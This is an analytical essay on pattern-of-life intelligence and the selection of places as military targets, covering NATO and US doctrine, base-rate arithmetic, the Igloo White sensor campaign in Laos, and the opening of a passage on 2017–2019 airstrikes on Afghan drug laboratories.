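# Pattern-of-life intelligence and the automated selection of places as military targets

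## How observed routine becomes a place to attack

Pattern-of-life analysis records the routine of a person, group or place over time, in order to predict what will happen next or notice a departure from the routine. Police forces and retailers do versions of it, and armed forces use it partly to choose what to attack. Military analysts watch a stretch of road, a river crossing or a walled compound for days or months, note who comes and when, and try to work out what the place is for. They usually combine several sources, such as aerial imagery, intercepted signals and informants' reports, into one assessment, a process called intelligence fusion. Machines have done a growing share of both the watching and the fusion since the late 1960s, when US forces laid sensors along the Ho Chi Minh Trail and fed the signals to computers. People still disagree about how much of the judgement involved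 software can do without a person.

A geographic target is a place that a force attacks because of what it believes happens there, whereas it may attack a named person wherever he is. A place can also serve as evidence about other people. If analysts conclude that a compound is a weapons store, they may propose bombing it, and the case for the strike then depends on that one conclusion. Or they may leave it standing and follow the cars that drive out, treating the compound as a reason to suspect them. This use adds an inference that can fail, because the compound may hold weapons even though the driver only delivered bread. If the analysts are wrong about the compound, their mistake also casts suspicion on everyone who visits it.

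Official definitions differ on whether a place must perform a function for the enemy before it counts as a target. In NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Joint Targeting* (2021), a target can be "any area, structure, object, person, or group of people" on which a force could have an effect. The United States entered a formal reservation to this definition. Its own, in the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), covers only an entity or object that performs a function for the adversary. Under the American definition, a useful location does not by itself make a stretch of ground a target; someone has to say what the ground does for the enemy. Both doctrines sort targets into five types (facility, individual, virtual, equipment, organization). None of these is a bare area, so a ford or a bend in a track is presumably recorded as a facility. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *CJCSI 3370.01B*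 (2016), an instruction on how to develop targets, has a separate annex for facilities.

A sensor can measure a building's location, size and heat output, but not what the building does for the enemy. The Joint Chiefs of Staff concede that such functional characteristics are "often difficult to discern" and call for deductive and inductive reasoning from known facts. The first functional characteristic on their list is the target's "normal or reported activity". Because analysts cannot observe a building's purpose directly, they use pattern-of-life analysis to infer it from the routine they see there.

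### The targeting cycle

The targeting cycle runs from a commander's aim, through finding, checking and approving a target, to the attack and its assessment. NATO and the United States both divide it into six phases, with slightly different names. The Joint Targeting School's *Joint Targeting Staff Course Syllabus* (2026) schedules ten days of lectures and exercises in August 2026, in which American and allied staff learn the same cycle.

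Targeting starts with the commander's objectives and guidance. If the aim is to cut off an enemy's fuel, analysts look for fuel, so even before they start watching, the aim has shaped what will seem suspicious to them.

Analysts do most of the interpreting in the next stage, target development. They break the enemy down into systems, such as air defence or fuel supply, then into components and individual targets, and open an electronic folder for each candidate. At the basic level, NATO requires each candidate's identification, location, function, significance and description. A board of operations, intelligence and legal staff then validates the candidate by checking it against the commander's aims, the law and the rules of engagement (the orders that govern when troops may use force). NATO's definition of validation also covers the accuracy and credibility of the sources behind the target.

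The remaining phases are more mechanical, though not entirely. Specialists match weapons to the target and estimate the harm to civilians and their property. The commander approves a ranked list and assigns forces. Units plan and carry out the attack. Staff then assess the result.

This is deliberate targeting, the slower process. Dynamic targeting fits the same work into the current day's operations when something unplanned turns up. The Joint Chiefs of Staff ask for the same diligence in both, but accept that staff may know less about a hurriedly found target by the time of the strike. Staff who detect something new must decide whether it needs action now, can wait, matches a target already on file, or is not a target. If they cannot tell, they are supposed to record it as "unknown" and keep looking, but this is the answer they are most likely to skip when time is short.

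Positive identification precedes an attack. NATO describes it as reasonable certainty that what is at a given location is a valid military objective. It has two components, function and location. The methods NATO lists include visual recognition, electronic emissions, friend-or-foe transponders and biometric data. These suit a tank, a radar or a wanted man, but are much less useful for a farmhouse, whose function may be a matter of opinion even when its location is known to the metre.

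### Where someone has to interpret

An analyst needs a baseline to judge whether traffic at a ford is unusual, and somebody has to choose which weeks it covers. If it comes from two weeks of video in a slack season, harvest traffic can look like a mobilisation. If the drone is free only at night, the baseline will leave out daytime traffic. Foreign analysts also rely on their own sense of ordinary behaviour, which may mislead them in a district where most households own a rifle or where men gather before dawn to pray.

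The next judgement is what a departure from the routine means. Thirty visitors arriving at a quiet compound are an anomaly in the record, and the record alone will not settle whether they came for a council of war or a funeral. Analysts also reason in the other direction, from resemblance: this convoy moves the way enemy convoys move, so it is probably one. Either way the inference depends on how often innocent people do the same thing, and that is a number that watching the enemy will not supply. (The same records can protect people, it should be said. A planner who knows that a workshop is empty after ten at night can choose that hour.)

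Fusion adds confidence only to the extent that the sources could have disagreed, and two reports may not be independent. One informant may talk to two agencies, each of which files a report. An intercepted call may send a drone to a house, and the analyst who watches the video has already heard what the caller said. NATO's check on the accuracy and credibility of sources is meant to catch a different fault, since a credible source can still be counted twice.

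The use of a place can also change while its location stays the same. American doctrine lists time as a characteristic of targets, but the entries (when a target will appear, how long it will stay, how long it will remain recognisable as a threat) mostly describe things that move. For a building, the important measure of time is the age of the last good information about who uses it. The Joint Chiefs of Staff tell staff to check during execution that a planned target is accurately located and still serves the commander's objectives. They also want intelligence agencies to have another chance to raise concerns if considerable time has passed since validation. But a barracks that has become a clinic may look much the same from above, so somebody has to seek new information even when nothing seems wrong with the old.

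The American targeting cycle has one step that could catch misread places, called vetting, in which the wider intelligence agencies review whether a target has been correctly identified. Vetting is optional. The commander requests it for targets that he thinks carry a high risk of mischaracterisation or also serve civilians, and the agencies' answer does not restrict his authority to strike. The Joint Chiefs reasonably argue that vetting every target would overwhelm the agencies and leave less attention for the hard cases. But this works only if the commander can recognise the hard cases beforehand, and a school that everyone takes for a depot does not look like one.

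Damage assessment after the strike may not reveal a wrongly chosen target either. It is the attacker's own estimate of what was hit and with what effect, and the doctrine divides it into physical damage, loss of function and the effect on the wider enemy system. A collapsed roof is good evidence that the bomb worked, but unless something in the wreckage shows how the building was used, there is very little evidence that it ever had the function recorded in its target folder. NATO also wants assessment to include a way of tracking civilian casualties, which could reveal such errors where someone is able to investigate.

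The American manual illustrates most of this with a model operation. In September 2003 a US-led task force in the Sami Ghar mountains of Afghanistan assigned signals intelligence, informants and imagery to a target it wanted to strike. Analysis of the combined information confirmed the target, in the manual's words, "by establishing an exploitable pattern". Civil affairs teams used radio and posters to tell local people to avoid activities in the area. On the night of 16 September intelligence sources detected the target outside a remote village. Staff checked the likely collateral damage, then an AC-130 gunship attacked, and the task force counted eight enemy dead.

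The target here was evidently a moving group of people rather than the mountainside, but being there counted as evidence that someone was a fighter. If civilians heeded the warnings, anyone still there was more likely to be a fighter, though a shepherd who had missed the broadcast would have looked the same. The claim of success rests on informants, teams that entered the area, and intelligence that fighters had orders to split into smaller groups. The Joint Chiefs of Staff took the account from a magazine article by five officers, and it includes no outside check on who the eight were.

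### A thousand vehicles on an invented track

The effect of rare targets on the reliability of a warning is easier to see with numbers. The following example is invented.

Suppose 1,000 vehicles use a desert track in a month, and 20 of them carry contraband. The base rate, which is the share of observed vehicles that are what the analyst is looking for, is 2%. Software examines every vehicle and flags 90% of those with contraband and 5% of those without. It therefore flags 18 of the 20 vehicles with contraband and 49 of the other 980. Those 49 are false positives, vehicles wrongly marked as targets. Although the software's detection rates sound good, only 18 of the 67 flagged vehicles, or about 27%, carry contraband.

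The general rule is Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of contraband once there has been a flag:

P(contraband | flag) = P(flag | contraband) × P(contraband) ÷ [P(flag | contraband) × P(contraband) + P(flag | no contraband) × P(no contraband)]

With the numbers above, that is 0.90 × 0.02 ÷ (0.90 × 0.02 + 0.05 × 0.98), or 0.018 ÷ 0.067, or about 0.27.

The share of flags that are right depends on how common contraband is, as well as on the error rates. With the same software, 82% of flags would be right on a track where 200 vehicles in a thousand carry contraband, but only about 3.5% would be right where two in a thousand do. So a detector that performed well in a test with many smugglers can perform terribly on an ordinary road, with no change to its code.

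If a second source, such as a ground sensor, has the same error rates, how much it adds depends on whether it is independent of the first. Bayes' rule is easier to apply here using odds. Before any flag, the odds of contraband are 20 to 980, or 1 to 49. A smuggler is 18 times as likely to be flagged as anyone else (90% against 5%), so one flag moves the odds to 18 to 49. A second flag from an independent source multiplies them by 18 again, to 324 to 49, a probability of about 87%. A second flag from a source that merely repeats the first leaves the odds unchanged. A source that half the time copies the first and otherwise judges for itself falls somewhere in between.

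| How the second source behaves | Smugglers flagged by both | Others flagged by both | Share of double flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent, same error rates | 16.2 | 2.5 | 87% |
| Copies the first half the time | 17.1 | 25.7 | 40% |
| Only repeats the first | 18 | 49 | 27% |

The middle row is perhaps the most worrying, because copying at half the full level removes far more than half of the benefit. A reader could not tell from a folder marked "two sources" whether the figure was 87% or 40%.

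Two sources are independent if, among vehicles carrying contraband and separately among those without it, one source's result doesn't help predict the other's. They are not independent if one copies the other or if the same thing causes errors in both. Shared errors can occur even when the sources use different technologies. If the software looks for trucks riding low on their springs and the ground sensor looks for heavy axles, a truck full of melons will fool both.

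Requiring two flags also lets more smugglers through, about four of the 20 instead of two, and that matters to a commander who is losing soldiers to whatever comes down the track. Even when only 27% of the people flagged are smugglers, a flag picks them out at more than 13 times the rate of a random check, which makes it an excellent reason to look again. It does harm when it is passed on as a finding rather than a lead.

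Suppose an analyst uses the flagged vehicles to judge whether the track itself is a smuggling route that deserves attack, and sees 67 flags in a month. Given the 5% error rate, a track with no contraband would have produced about 50, so only the 17 extra flags are evidence of smuggling. Even that depends on knowing the error rate on this track. If local trucks are older and more overloaded than those in the test, and the true rate of false flags is 6.7%, a track with no contraband would also produce 67. And if the analyst is right that the track is a smuggling route, 98% of the vehicles on it still carry nothing of interest.

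In practice, the base rate is usually unknown. A force could estimate it from past strikes by counting how many of the targets it hit were what it thought they were. But if its only record is its own damage assessments, and those assume each target had the function attributed to it, the false positives go uncounted and the estimate is too high.

### The legal tests and the no-strike list

A correct flag in the invented example would show that a truck carries contraband, but not that anyone may lawfully bomb it. The law of armed conflict sets four tests that matter when the target is a place.

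The place must be a military objective, meaning an object that contributes effectively to military action and whose destruction offers a definite military advantage. Distinction requires attackers to tell military objectives from civilian objects and attack only the former. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian losses would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. Attackers must also take precautions. They must do everything feasible to verify the target, choose means that avoid or at least minimise civilian harm, and call off the attack if the place turns out not to be a military objective or the harm would be excessive. The law judges all this by what was known at the time, but NATO holds those who carry out an attack both to the facts available to them and to those that "they should reasonably have obtained".

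NATO requires "reasonable certainty" about a target but does not set a percentage. Under its doctrine, if there is doubt whether an object normally used for civilian purposes is contributing to military action, it is presumed not to be. The United States rejects this in another reservation, holding that customary law contains no such presumption and that one might demand more certainty than combat allows. The disagreement matters for pattern-of-life work because the object in doubt is usually a house, a shop or a civilian truck. Under NATO's rule, an analyst with a 27% flag on a house should treat it as civilian. Under the American view, the analyst has no such presumption to apply, though attacks must still be directed only at military objectives.

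Allies also disagree about places with both military and civilian uses. In NATO's example, a hospital that contains an enemy command post keeps its protected status and counts as dual-use as long as it still treats patients. In its reservation, the United States holds that an object either is a military objective or is not, and that a hospital put to military use loses its protected status even while its wards are open. Germany objected that a dual-use facility is by definition a valid military objective. On any of these readings, the civilians inside still count in the proportionality test. An observer who has established that a command post is in the building therefore also needs to know what else still goes on there.

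The no-strike list, the administrative safeguard for such places, is a register of objects that forces must not attack, such as hospitals, schools, religious sites and the embassies of neutral countries. It is separate from the target lists, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff want staff to keep it updated. If staff examine a place as a possible target and find that it is not one, they may add it directly to the no-strike list. *CJCSI 3160.01B* (2015), the Joint Chiefs' instruction that governs the list, has separate steps for identifying protected places, verifying the entries and changing a place's status. The military has since revised the instruction, and the Joint Targeting School now teaches from edition E. Any such register protects only the places someone has entered. A clinic that opened last spring may be missing, and a computer that compares the target list with the no-strike list will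 then find no conflict, even though the clinic's absence is no evidence that the building is military.

### Four jobs called automation

People who argue over whether software should choose targets are often talking about different software. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) complain in *Stop Saying "AI"* that both critics and enthusiasts treat military AI as one thing, when an objection to one kind of system may not apply to another. They separately discuss systems that process intelligence, systems that recommend targets, and autonomous weapons. For places under observation, a slightly different division into four tasks is useful.

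The simplest task is detecting objects, such as a truck in a frame. Developers can test detection against images that people have labelled, and the error rates in the invented example are the kind this test produces.

Combining sources is harder to test. The software has to determine whether the truck in the video is the one the ground sensor picked up, whether the phone belongs to the driver, and whether an informant's report adds anything to the intercept. It matters most here that the sources are independent of each other, and a single fused score can hide the fact that they aren't.

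Recommending a target requires identifying what is there, then judging what it is for and whether it is worth attacking. A decision-support system is software that finds, ranks or recommends targets while a person formally decides. Wood and colleagues date decision-support software in general to the 1970s, when it ran on hand-built decision trees. Developers now train it on data, so the reasons for a particular ranking may not be written down as a rule anywhere.

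The last task is approving an attack, which includes judging whether it is proportionate and taking responsibility for that judgement. The Joint Chiefs of Staff rule out making this decision "solely through a mechanistic or numeric process" when a strike may kill civilians or damage their property. NATO describes its method of estimating collateral damage as an aid to the commander's judgement, not a replacement for it.

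One product can perform several of these tasks. Wood and colleagues describe MetaConstellation, made by the US data company Palantir, which draws on satellites, radars, acoustic detectors, ships' tracking signals and social media posts. Image-recognition models find vehicles and buildings, language models search text for names and places, and the platform combines the results. Palantir says the platform can also alert users when conditions they have set are met, and answer questions in plain English. Wood and colleagues caution that journalists often repeat the company's marketing without scrutiny. Whether an alert counts as detection or recommendation depends largely on who wrote the condition and what the recipient does next.

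Human approval does not guarantee that a target has been correctly identified. An officer who receives a location, a label and a confidence score can judge whether striking a weapons store would be proportionate. To check that the site is a weapons store, the officer would have to re-examine how the baseline was chosen, what the anomaly means and where each report came from, and may have neither the time nor the access to do so. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without enough checking, is a separate problem.

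## Igloo White: sensors and computers on the Ho Chi Minh Trail, 1967–1973

In 1966 US Secretary of Defense Robert McNamara wanted an alternative to bombing North Vietnam, which had done little to slow the flow of troops and supplies to the South. Much of that traffic used the Ho Chi Minh Trail, a network of roads and paths through the jungle of southern Laos. Laos was officially neutral, so the United States could not send large numbers of soldiers there to block the roads. According to *Igloo White* (Correll, 2004), a group of university scientists known as the Jasons advised McNamara that a barrier of mines and battery-powered sensors, supported from the air, could perhaps be in place within a year or so.

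Igloo White, the barrier in Laos, began operating in late 1967. A companion barrier across South Vietnam failed. Task Force Alpha, an Air Force unit of about 400 people, ran Igloo White from Nakhon Phanom in Thailand. Congress's auditors at the General Accounting Office later examined the whole sensor programme, including its use inside South Vietnam. Their report, *Cost and Effectiveness of Electronic Sensor and Surveillance Systems*, puts the programme's cost at $1.4 billion for the fiscal years 1967 to 1970.

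Sensors could detect that something heavy was moving on the trail, but not who owned it or what it carried, so planners had to infer this from its location. According to GAO, forces used the sensors mainly in areas where any movement "is considered evidence of unfriendly activity". In effect, planners assumed that 100% of the movement there was hostile. This was probably close to the truth for trucks driving at night down a military supply road, but the sensors could not have shown it to be wrong. Less often, the place itself was the target. Task Force Alpha also used sensor data to find truck parks and storage areas, which aircraft could attack at any time.

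### From a tripped sensor to a strike

The most common sensor was a 31-inch spike that detected ground vibrations. It buried itself on landing and left an antenna showing among the foliage. Acoustic sensors, adapted from the Navy's submarine-hunting buoys, picked up engines and voices. They either hung in the trees by their parachutes or stuck in the earth. Aircraft dropped most sensors in strings of five or six so that at least three in each string would survive. The National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *Igloo White* reports that more than 20,000 sensors were dropped in Laos and that 80% worked after the drop. Their batteries ran down within weeks, so replacements had to be dropped.

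The sensors' signals were too weak to reach Thailand, so aircraft circled the trail day and night to relay them. Until late 1970 the Air Force used a converted airliner, the EC-121R, with a crew of 17 or 18. Some of the crew also analysed the signals, partly in case the radio link or the computers failed. Unlike the airmen at the screens in Thailand, they could listen to the microphones directly. For parts of the trail outside the range of the relay equipment, the crews analysed the signals by hand and called in the results.

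At Nakhon Phanom, two IBM 360-65 computers, among the most powerful then available, collated the signals. They stored maps of the trail and the position of every sensor, so they could immediately match a signal to a spot on a road. Analysts looked for a "sequence", in which the sensors in one string went off one after another as a vehicle passed.

The order of the signals gave the vehicle's direction, and the time between them gave its speed. As an invented example, suppose two sensors 400 metres apart go off 96 seconds apart. The truck is travelling at 15 km/h, and if it keeps that speed it will reach a point 5 km down the road in 20 minutes. The prediction works because a truck in the jungle can hardly leave the road, so its future position depends only on the distance it travels. But if the road gets steeper and the truck slows to 12 km/h, it will still be a kilometre short of the point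 when the aircraft arrives.

People did most of what followed. An Air Force historical study of the 1970–71 dry season, available on a veterans' website (Project CHECO, 2020), describes analysts combining sensor data with photographs, aircrew sightings and other intelligence. Every day they nominated targets to Seventh Air Force, the headquarters in Saigon that controlled the strikes. If the target was a moving truck, Task Force Alpha radioed an airborne command post, which could pass the report to a forward air controller, a pilot who found targets and directed other aircraft onto them. Ordinarily, then, someone tried to look at the truck before anyone bombed it. At night the controller would light the target with flares and lead the attacking pilot to it.

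There were far too many sequences for the airborne command post to handle. In the dry season of 1969–70, by Project CHECO's estimate, Task Force Alpha passed on only 4% of the sequences it processed, and the command post relayed about an eighth of these. So roughly one sequence in 200 reached anyone who could act on it, and the reports that went through the command post produced less than 1% of the trucks that aircrews claimed. From October 1970 Task Force Alpha could radio the aircraft directly. By March and April 1971 it was passing on about 30% of sequences, and the crews who received them claimed 1,885 trucks destroyed and 398 damaged, a fifth of all claims for those two months. Project CHECO did not give the sensors full credit even for these claims, because nobody knew how many trucks the same crews would have found on their own.

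The Commando Bolt programme came closest to automating the choice of when and where to bomb. It was used in bad weather over heavily defended stretches of road, where a controller could not easily look for trucks. Aircraft circled until a long string of sensors detected trucks. Task Force Alpha then directed them to a preset point along the string and timed the attack using the computer's estimate of when the trucks would pass it. If no trucks came, the aircraft bombed one of several fixed targets that Task Force Alpha had chosen for the day. People had picked the points and approved the missions, but the attacks did not require anyone to see the trucks.

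### A zone and not a point

In February 1971 Brigadier General William Evans, who handled sensors for the Air Force, told reporters, "We are not bombing a precise point on the ground." He said the sensors detected sound, not images, and could not locate each truck precisely enough. Aircraft therefore used area weapons to cover the zone where the trucks were supposed to be.

The bombing was also inaccurate. In *Air Activity in Southeast Asia*, an undated memo to President Nixon, apparently from 1970, Kissinger put the expected error at 1,000 feet or more at night in bad weather, when the trucks tended to move. An ordinary 500-pound bomb was lethal to a truck over only about 75 square feet, and drivers often kept 200 yards apart. Even with a perfect prediction, a pilot would have had a poor chance of hitting a truck. Photo interpreters also found errors of several thousand metres on the standard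 charts of southern Laos, according to *The War against Trucks*, the Air Force's official history (Nalty, 2005).

Bombing a zone was a sensible response to all this uncertainty, but it made the results harder to check. When a pilot scattered small bombs through cloud from 15,000 feet, there was no specific truck that someone could check afterwards to see whether it was burning.

### False alarms and silent roads

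Wind, thunder, rain, earth tremors and animals, especially frogs, all set off the seismic sensors. Waiting for the sensors in a string to trigger in sequence should have removed many of these false alarms, since a truck would trip them one after another while thunder would shake them all at once. This would have been less effective against false alarms from other things moving down the road. Correll reports that the North Vietnamese drove animals up the trail to produce false signals. They also destroyed sensors and hung buckets of urine in the trees to fool chemical sensors that detected people by their sweat and urine. GAO's report gives no false alarm rate because GAO left out operating statistics to keep the report unclassified.

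It is even harder to establish whether bombs meant for trucks killed civilians. In 1971 two Senate staff members, James Lowenstein and Richard Moose, investigated the war in Laos. The White House's *Summary of Moose/Lowenstein Report on Laos* (1971) reports that they found the rules of engagement seemed to make it impossible to bomb villages, yet American civilian employees knew of "plenty of instances" in which aircraft had hit civilian targets. The US embassy apparently did not regularly review photographs of individual strikes. These findings concern Laos as a whole, and the summary does not connect any of the cases with sensors.

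The system could also miss traffic. At the height of the bombing, the North Vietnamese were building a mile or two of new road a day, and some entire routes had no sensors because the Americans did not know they existed. Operators watching screens in Thailand could not tell a busy road without sensors from an empty one. Aircrews and ground teams made up for some of this, and Nalty says that visual observation, mostly by forward air controllers and crews looking for targets, produced more data than the advanced technology did.

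After January 1972 the sensors registered a steep fall in truck traffic through southern Laos. This might have meant that the bombing was working, that the season's supplies had already gone through, or that the drivers had found other roads. In March North Vietnam invaded the South with forces that included tanks. These had travelled the whole length of the trail undetected, although the sensor network was supposed to detect large armoured vehicles on the supply route. The bombing then shifted to North Vietnam. Igloo White's operations on the trail dwindled during 1972 and stopped, and the Air Force shipped the computers home. In March 1973 Seventh Air Force moved its headquarters into Task Force Alpha's old building.

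### How many trucks?

Seventh Air Force reported 6,000 trucks destroyed or damaged on the trail in the dry season of 1968–69, 10,000 in 1969–70 and 20,000 in 1970–71. The Senate staff wrote in 1971 that most US officials did not take such figures seriously, and that even Air Force officers generally discounted them by about 30%. They added that the latest annual total was well above the number of trucks the embassy believed existed in all of North Vietnam.

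Correll writes that the CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) discounted pilots' claims by 75%. The CIA's *Comments on Ambassador Sullivan's Cable on Air Operation in Laos, November 1967* (1967) describes a much smaller discount. The two agencies had agreed to count 75% of the trucks reported destroyed and 25% of those reported damaged. Correll's figure may come from the 75% discount on damaged trucks. The agencies discounted the claims because pilots often could not tell what had happened to a truck, several reports might describe the same one, and the North Vietnamese repaired or stripped wrecks.

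The agencies were still using the formula in 1972, when the CIA's *North Vietnam's Trucks and the War* applied it to Air Force claims for the calendar year 1971, rather than for a dry season. The Air Force had reported nearly 18,000 trucks destroyed and 7,000 damaged. The formula reduced these to 15,200 "effective" losses, a discount of about 39% on the combined claim and fairly close to the one the Senate staff had heard about.

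The CIA suspected that even its reduced figures were too high, and it had a way to check that did not depend on pilots. It had estimates of how many trucks North Vietnam had at the start of the war, how many it had imported and how many it had left. The losses that these estimates imply are a matter of arithmetic:

| North Vietnam's trucks, CIA estimates | Number |
|---|---|
| Stock in the early years of the war | 10,000–12,000 |
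| Imports, 1965–71 | 36,400 |
| Stock in early 1972 | 18,000–23,000 |
| Losses from all causes implied by the three figures above | 23,400–30,400 |
| "Effective" losses to air attack, after the discount | nearly 48,000 |
| Trucks the Air Force reported destroyed, 1965–71 | 54,319 |

The implied losses include trucks that wore out or fell into ravines, yet they are still well below even the discounted claims. The CIA acknowledged that its import figures might be too low, which could explain some of the gap. North Vietnam would have had to import at least 17,000 more trucks than the CIA knew about to explain all of it.

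Other evidence also cast doubt on the claimed truck kills. The National Security Council staff memo *Logistics and Force Diversion/Destruction Evidence on South Laos* (1971) estimated that about 2,500 trucks kept the trail running, so the claims implied that the North Vietnamese were replacing the whole fleet about every three weeks. Kissinger told Nixon that photographs taken after the strikes had never shown the expected number of disabled trucks, and that commanders rewarded pilots for reported destruction, which gave the pilots an incentive to exaggerate.

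### The case for the defence

Pilots may have undercounted the trucks they destroyed in at least one programme, Commando Bolt. Its crews reported 338 trucks destroyed in 2,586 strikes on moving targets between October 1970 and April 1971, about one for every eight strikes. Analysts at both Task Force Alpha and Seventh Air Force thought this count conservative. Over a slightly different period, weather completely hid the results of nearly 40% of such strikes, so crews may well have left out trucks they had destroyed but could not see.

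North Vietnam's orders for new trucks are better evidence, because the people placing them had no reason to exaggerate the US Air Force's success. Negroponte (1972), in *CIA Memorandum on North Vietnamese Trucks*, told Kissinger that North Vietnam had ordered 40% more trucks from the Soviet Union for delivery in 1972 than ever before. The CIA attributed this partly to the success of gunships (heavily armed transport aircraft). The Air Force historian Eduard Mark, whom Correll quotes, later found "a rough correspondence" between the number of trucks North Vietnam imported and the number the Air Force claimed to have destroyed in Laos. He said this did not prove the claims but did show that they were not absurd on their face.

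Mark's comparison is hard to reconcile with the CIA's figures from the time, which show about 16,700 trucks imported in 1969–71 and some 32,600 reported destroyed. Nearly all of the reported losses were presumably in Laos, because the bombing of the North had stopped. Mark may have had better import data. But if losses had matched imports, the number of trucks would have stayed level, and the CIA believed that it had roughly doubled since the early years of the war.

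The evidence from imports shows that North Vietnam was losing a great many trucks, but it is much weaker evidence that the sensors were effective. The National Security Council memo credits the AC-130 gunship with 70% of truck kills, and these aircraft mostly found their own targets, using infrared equipment, low-light television and a device that could detect truck engines from ten miles away. Published figures do not show how many trucks aircraft hit because Igloo White had found them. Even the Marines, who had disliked the barrier, praised the sensors for tracking the enemy around the besieged base at Khe Sanh in 1968, where troops were on hand to act on the warnings. GAO thought that sensors had probably saved some American lives, but judged an objective evaluation of their effectiveness "not feasible". Nalty concludes that the whole bombing campaign in southern Laos did no more than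 inconvenience the enemy.

### Self-assessed results

During the 1969–70 dry season, the Air Force sent reconnaissance jets at dawn to photograph places where crews had reported hitting trucks the night before. In the first six weeks, the photographs confirmed 7 of 103 claims. The Air Force accepted that the low number could have explanations such as crews giving the wrong coordinates, or the North Vietnamese dragging wrecks into the jungle while bad weather kept the jets away, and it did not lower its totals. These explanations are reasonable and may have been right, but it is hard to see what photographic evidence would have led the Air Force to lower its count.

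Aircrews supplied the counts of trucks destroyed, while the sensors were, according to Project CHECO, the prime source for estimates of how much the enemy moved into, through and out of southern Laos. The campaign's success depended on the difference between the amounts entering and leaving. According to the White House summary, the Senate staff reported that only 10% of the supplies entering Laos were getting through in 1971, compared with 33% the year before.

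Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 truckloads pass the sensors at the northern end. Bombs destroy ten, 60 leave by a road with sensors, and 30 leave by a new road without any. The sensors record 100 in and 60 out, so 40 appear to have been lost, four times the real number. If another 20 drivers switch to the new road the next year, the apparent losses rise to 60, even though bombs still destroy only ten. The gap in coverage hides trucks from attack and also makes the attacks look more successful. More sensors on the known roads would count the traffic there more exactly but would not reduce this error.

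False alarms could go unnoticed in a similar way. If animals set off a string of sensors and aircraft bombed the zone through cloud, the sensors might well stop signalling afterwards, just as they would if the bombs had destroyed a convoy. The false detections would stay in the record of recent traffic, which Task Force Alpha used to predict where trucks would be. Seventh Air Force increasingly used those predictions to decide where to send its aircraft.

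Analysts also had to estimate how many tons of supplies each explosion had destroyed. About two-thirds of the estimated losses came from secondary fires and explosions, which a bomb sets off in something on the ground, and Kissinger thought the tonnage assigned to each was little more than an arbitrary assumption. The CIA's *Logistics Impact of Interdiction Operations in South Laos* (1970) made the same criticism and found that the resulting estimates disagreed with other intelligence.

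Conflicting intelligence estimates are useful if someone investigates why they differ. In early 1971 the CIA had reports from North Vietnamese transport units on the trail that they were exceeding their quotas, while the DIA estimated that far fewer supplies were coming out at the southern end than a year before. The National Security Council memo pointed out that both could be right, because more might be going in while less came out. It criticized each agency for relying almost entirely on its own collection methods and not comparing the evidence from all sources.

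The Air Force did find one of its own errors during the same campaign. In October 1970, B-52s and smaller aircraft began cratering the roads in four areas near the North Vietnamese border. After a week, three areas showed little sign of activity, but the enemy was still repairing and using the road in the fourth. The Air Force discovered that an error in its charts had caused the B-52s' bombs to land an average of 1,600 feet too far northwest. It moved the release point the same distance southeast, and the bombs began to land on target.

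## Air strikes on suspected drug laboratories in Afghanistan, 2017–2019

On the night of 19 November 2017, American and Afghan aircraft began bombing buildings in Helmand, in southern Afghanistan, where commanders said traffickers were turning opium into heroin and paying the Taliban a share. The American campaign, Operation Iron Tempest, lasted about a year. Like the bombing of the Ho Chi Minh Trail, it aimed to cut off an enemy's supplies, in this case money, and the attackers again estimated their own results. This time, outsiders reached some of the bombed buildings and asked the neighbours what had gone on inside. *Bombing Heroin Labs in Afghanistan* (Mansfield, 2018) drew on fieldwork from ten days after the first strikes. Mansfield, a fellow of the London School of Economics, had by then studied the Afghan opium trade for some two decades, and he later checked much more of the campaign.

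Commanders targeted each building because they believed it brought the Taliban money. *The U.S. Sent Its Most Advanced Fighter Jets to Blow Up Cheap Opium Labs* (Hennigan, 2019) traces the idea to the bombing of the Islamic State's oil business in Iraq and Syria, which had supposedly cut that group's income by about 90 percent. Brigadier General Lance Bunch, who coordinated the Afghan campaign, denied that it was a counter-narcotics operation. Small Wars Journal quotes him as saying that its purpose was to attack the Taliban's revenue, whatever the source. By that standard, destroying drugs mattered only if it reduced the Taliban's income.

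The Pentagon had resisted an air campaign against drug laboratories for 16 years. Before 2017 it mostly supported ground raids, including those of an Afghan commando unit that destroyed 317 laboratories between January 2004 and August 2006. A raiding party sees the inside of a building before destroying it, and can arrest the people there. President Trump's new strategy for the region allowed General John Nicholson, the American commander in Afghanistan, to bomb sources of revenue even when no American or Afghan troops were fighting nearby. The statements from his command that researchers and UN investigators quote refer to surveillance and "comprehensive intelligence", but they do not explain how analysts combined their sources, and none mentions software.

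### What an idle laboratory looks like

A typical "laboratory" was a mud-walled compound that a family had moved out of or a tenant farmer had abandoned. It had at least two small buildings, one for storage and one where guards slept. The equipment consisted of steel barrels of about 200 litres, a press made by a local blacksmith, buckets and cloth.

A working laboratory was fairly easy to recognise. Workers stood the barrels in rows, usually outdoors because of the fumes, and heated them over wood or gas, so a thermal camera could detect them. Afterwards they carried the barrels inside, and the compound again looked much like neighbouring farmhouses, although an observer might still notice stained earth, a large woodpile or rows of shallow hollows where the barrels had stood.

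Laboratories worked only when they had orders. Operators reported that they were busy about half the time, and on no more than 20 days a month. Pattern-of-life analysis should be able to detect this work if observers watch long enough to see the fires, but five days may be too short. An operator without orders might stay idle for days or even weeks, so all five days could easily fall in the same gap. If working days were scattered at random, five days of watching would miss an active laboratory only about 3% of the time (0.5⁵).

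### Seventeen out of twenty-one

Mansfield (2019), in *Denying Revenue or Wasting Money?*, began with 23 publicity videos that the US command posted between November 2017 and April 2018, which showed the destruction of as many as 43 buildings. Analysts who knew the country located 29 of the compounds on satellite images and checked older and newer images against the dates of the strikes. The older images could also show when a compound was built and whether it had been repaired after an earlier attack. Seven more compounds that did not appear in the videos were identified through imagery and fieldwork.

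Afghan researchers then visited the town of Musa Qala and the market centre of Gandam Raiz, both in northern Helmand, and Bakwa, a district of Farah province to the west. They interviewed landlords, laboratory operators, workers and neighbours, and listed what each strike had destroyed. Mansfield found that people in this illegal trade were more willing to talk because the Americans had already bombed them, so they had less reason to fear that talking would make them a target.

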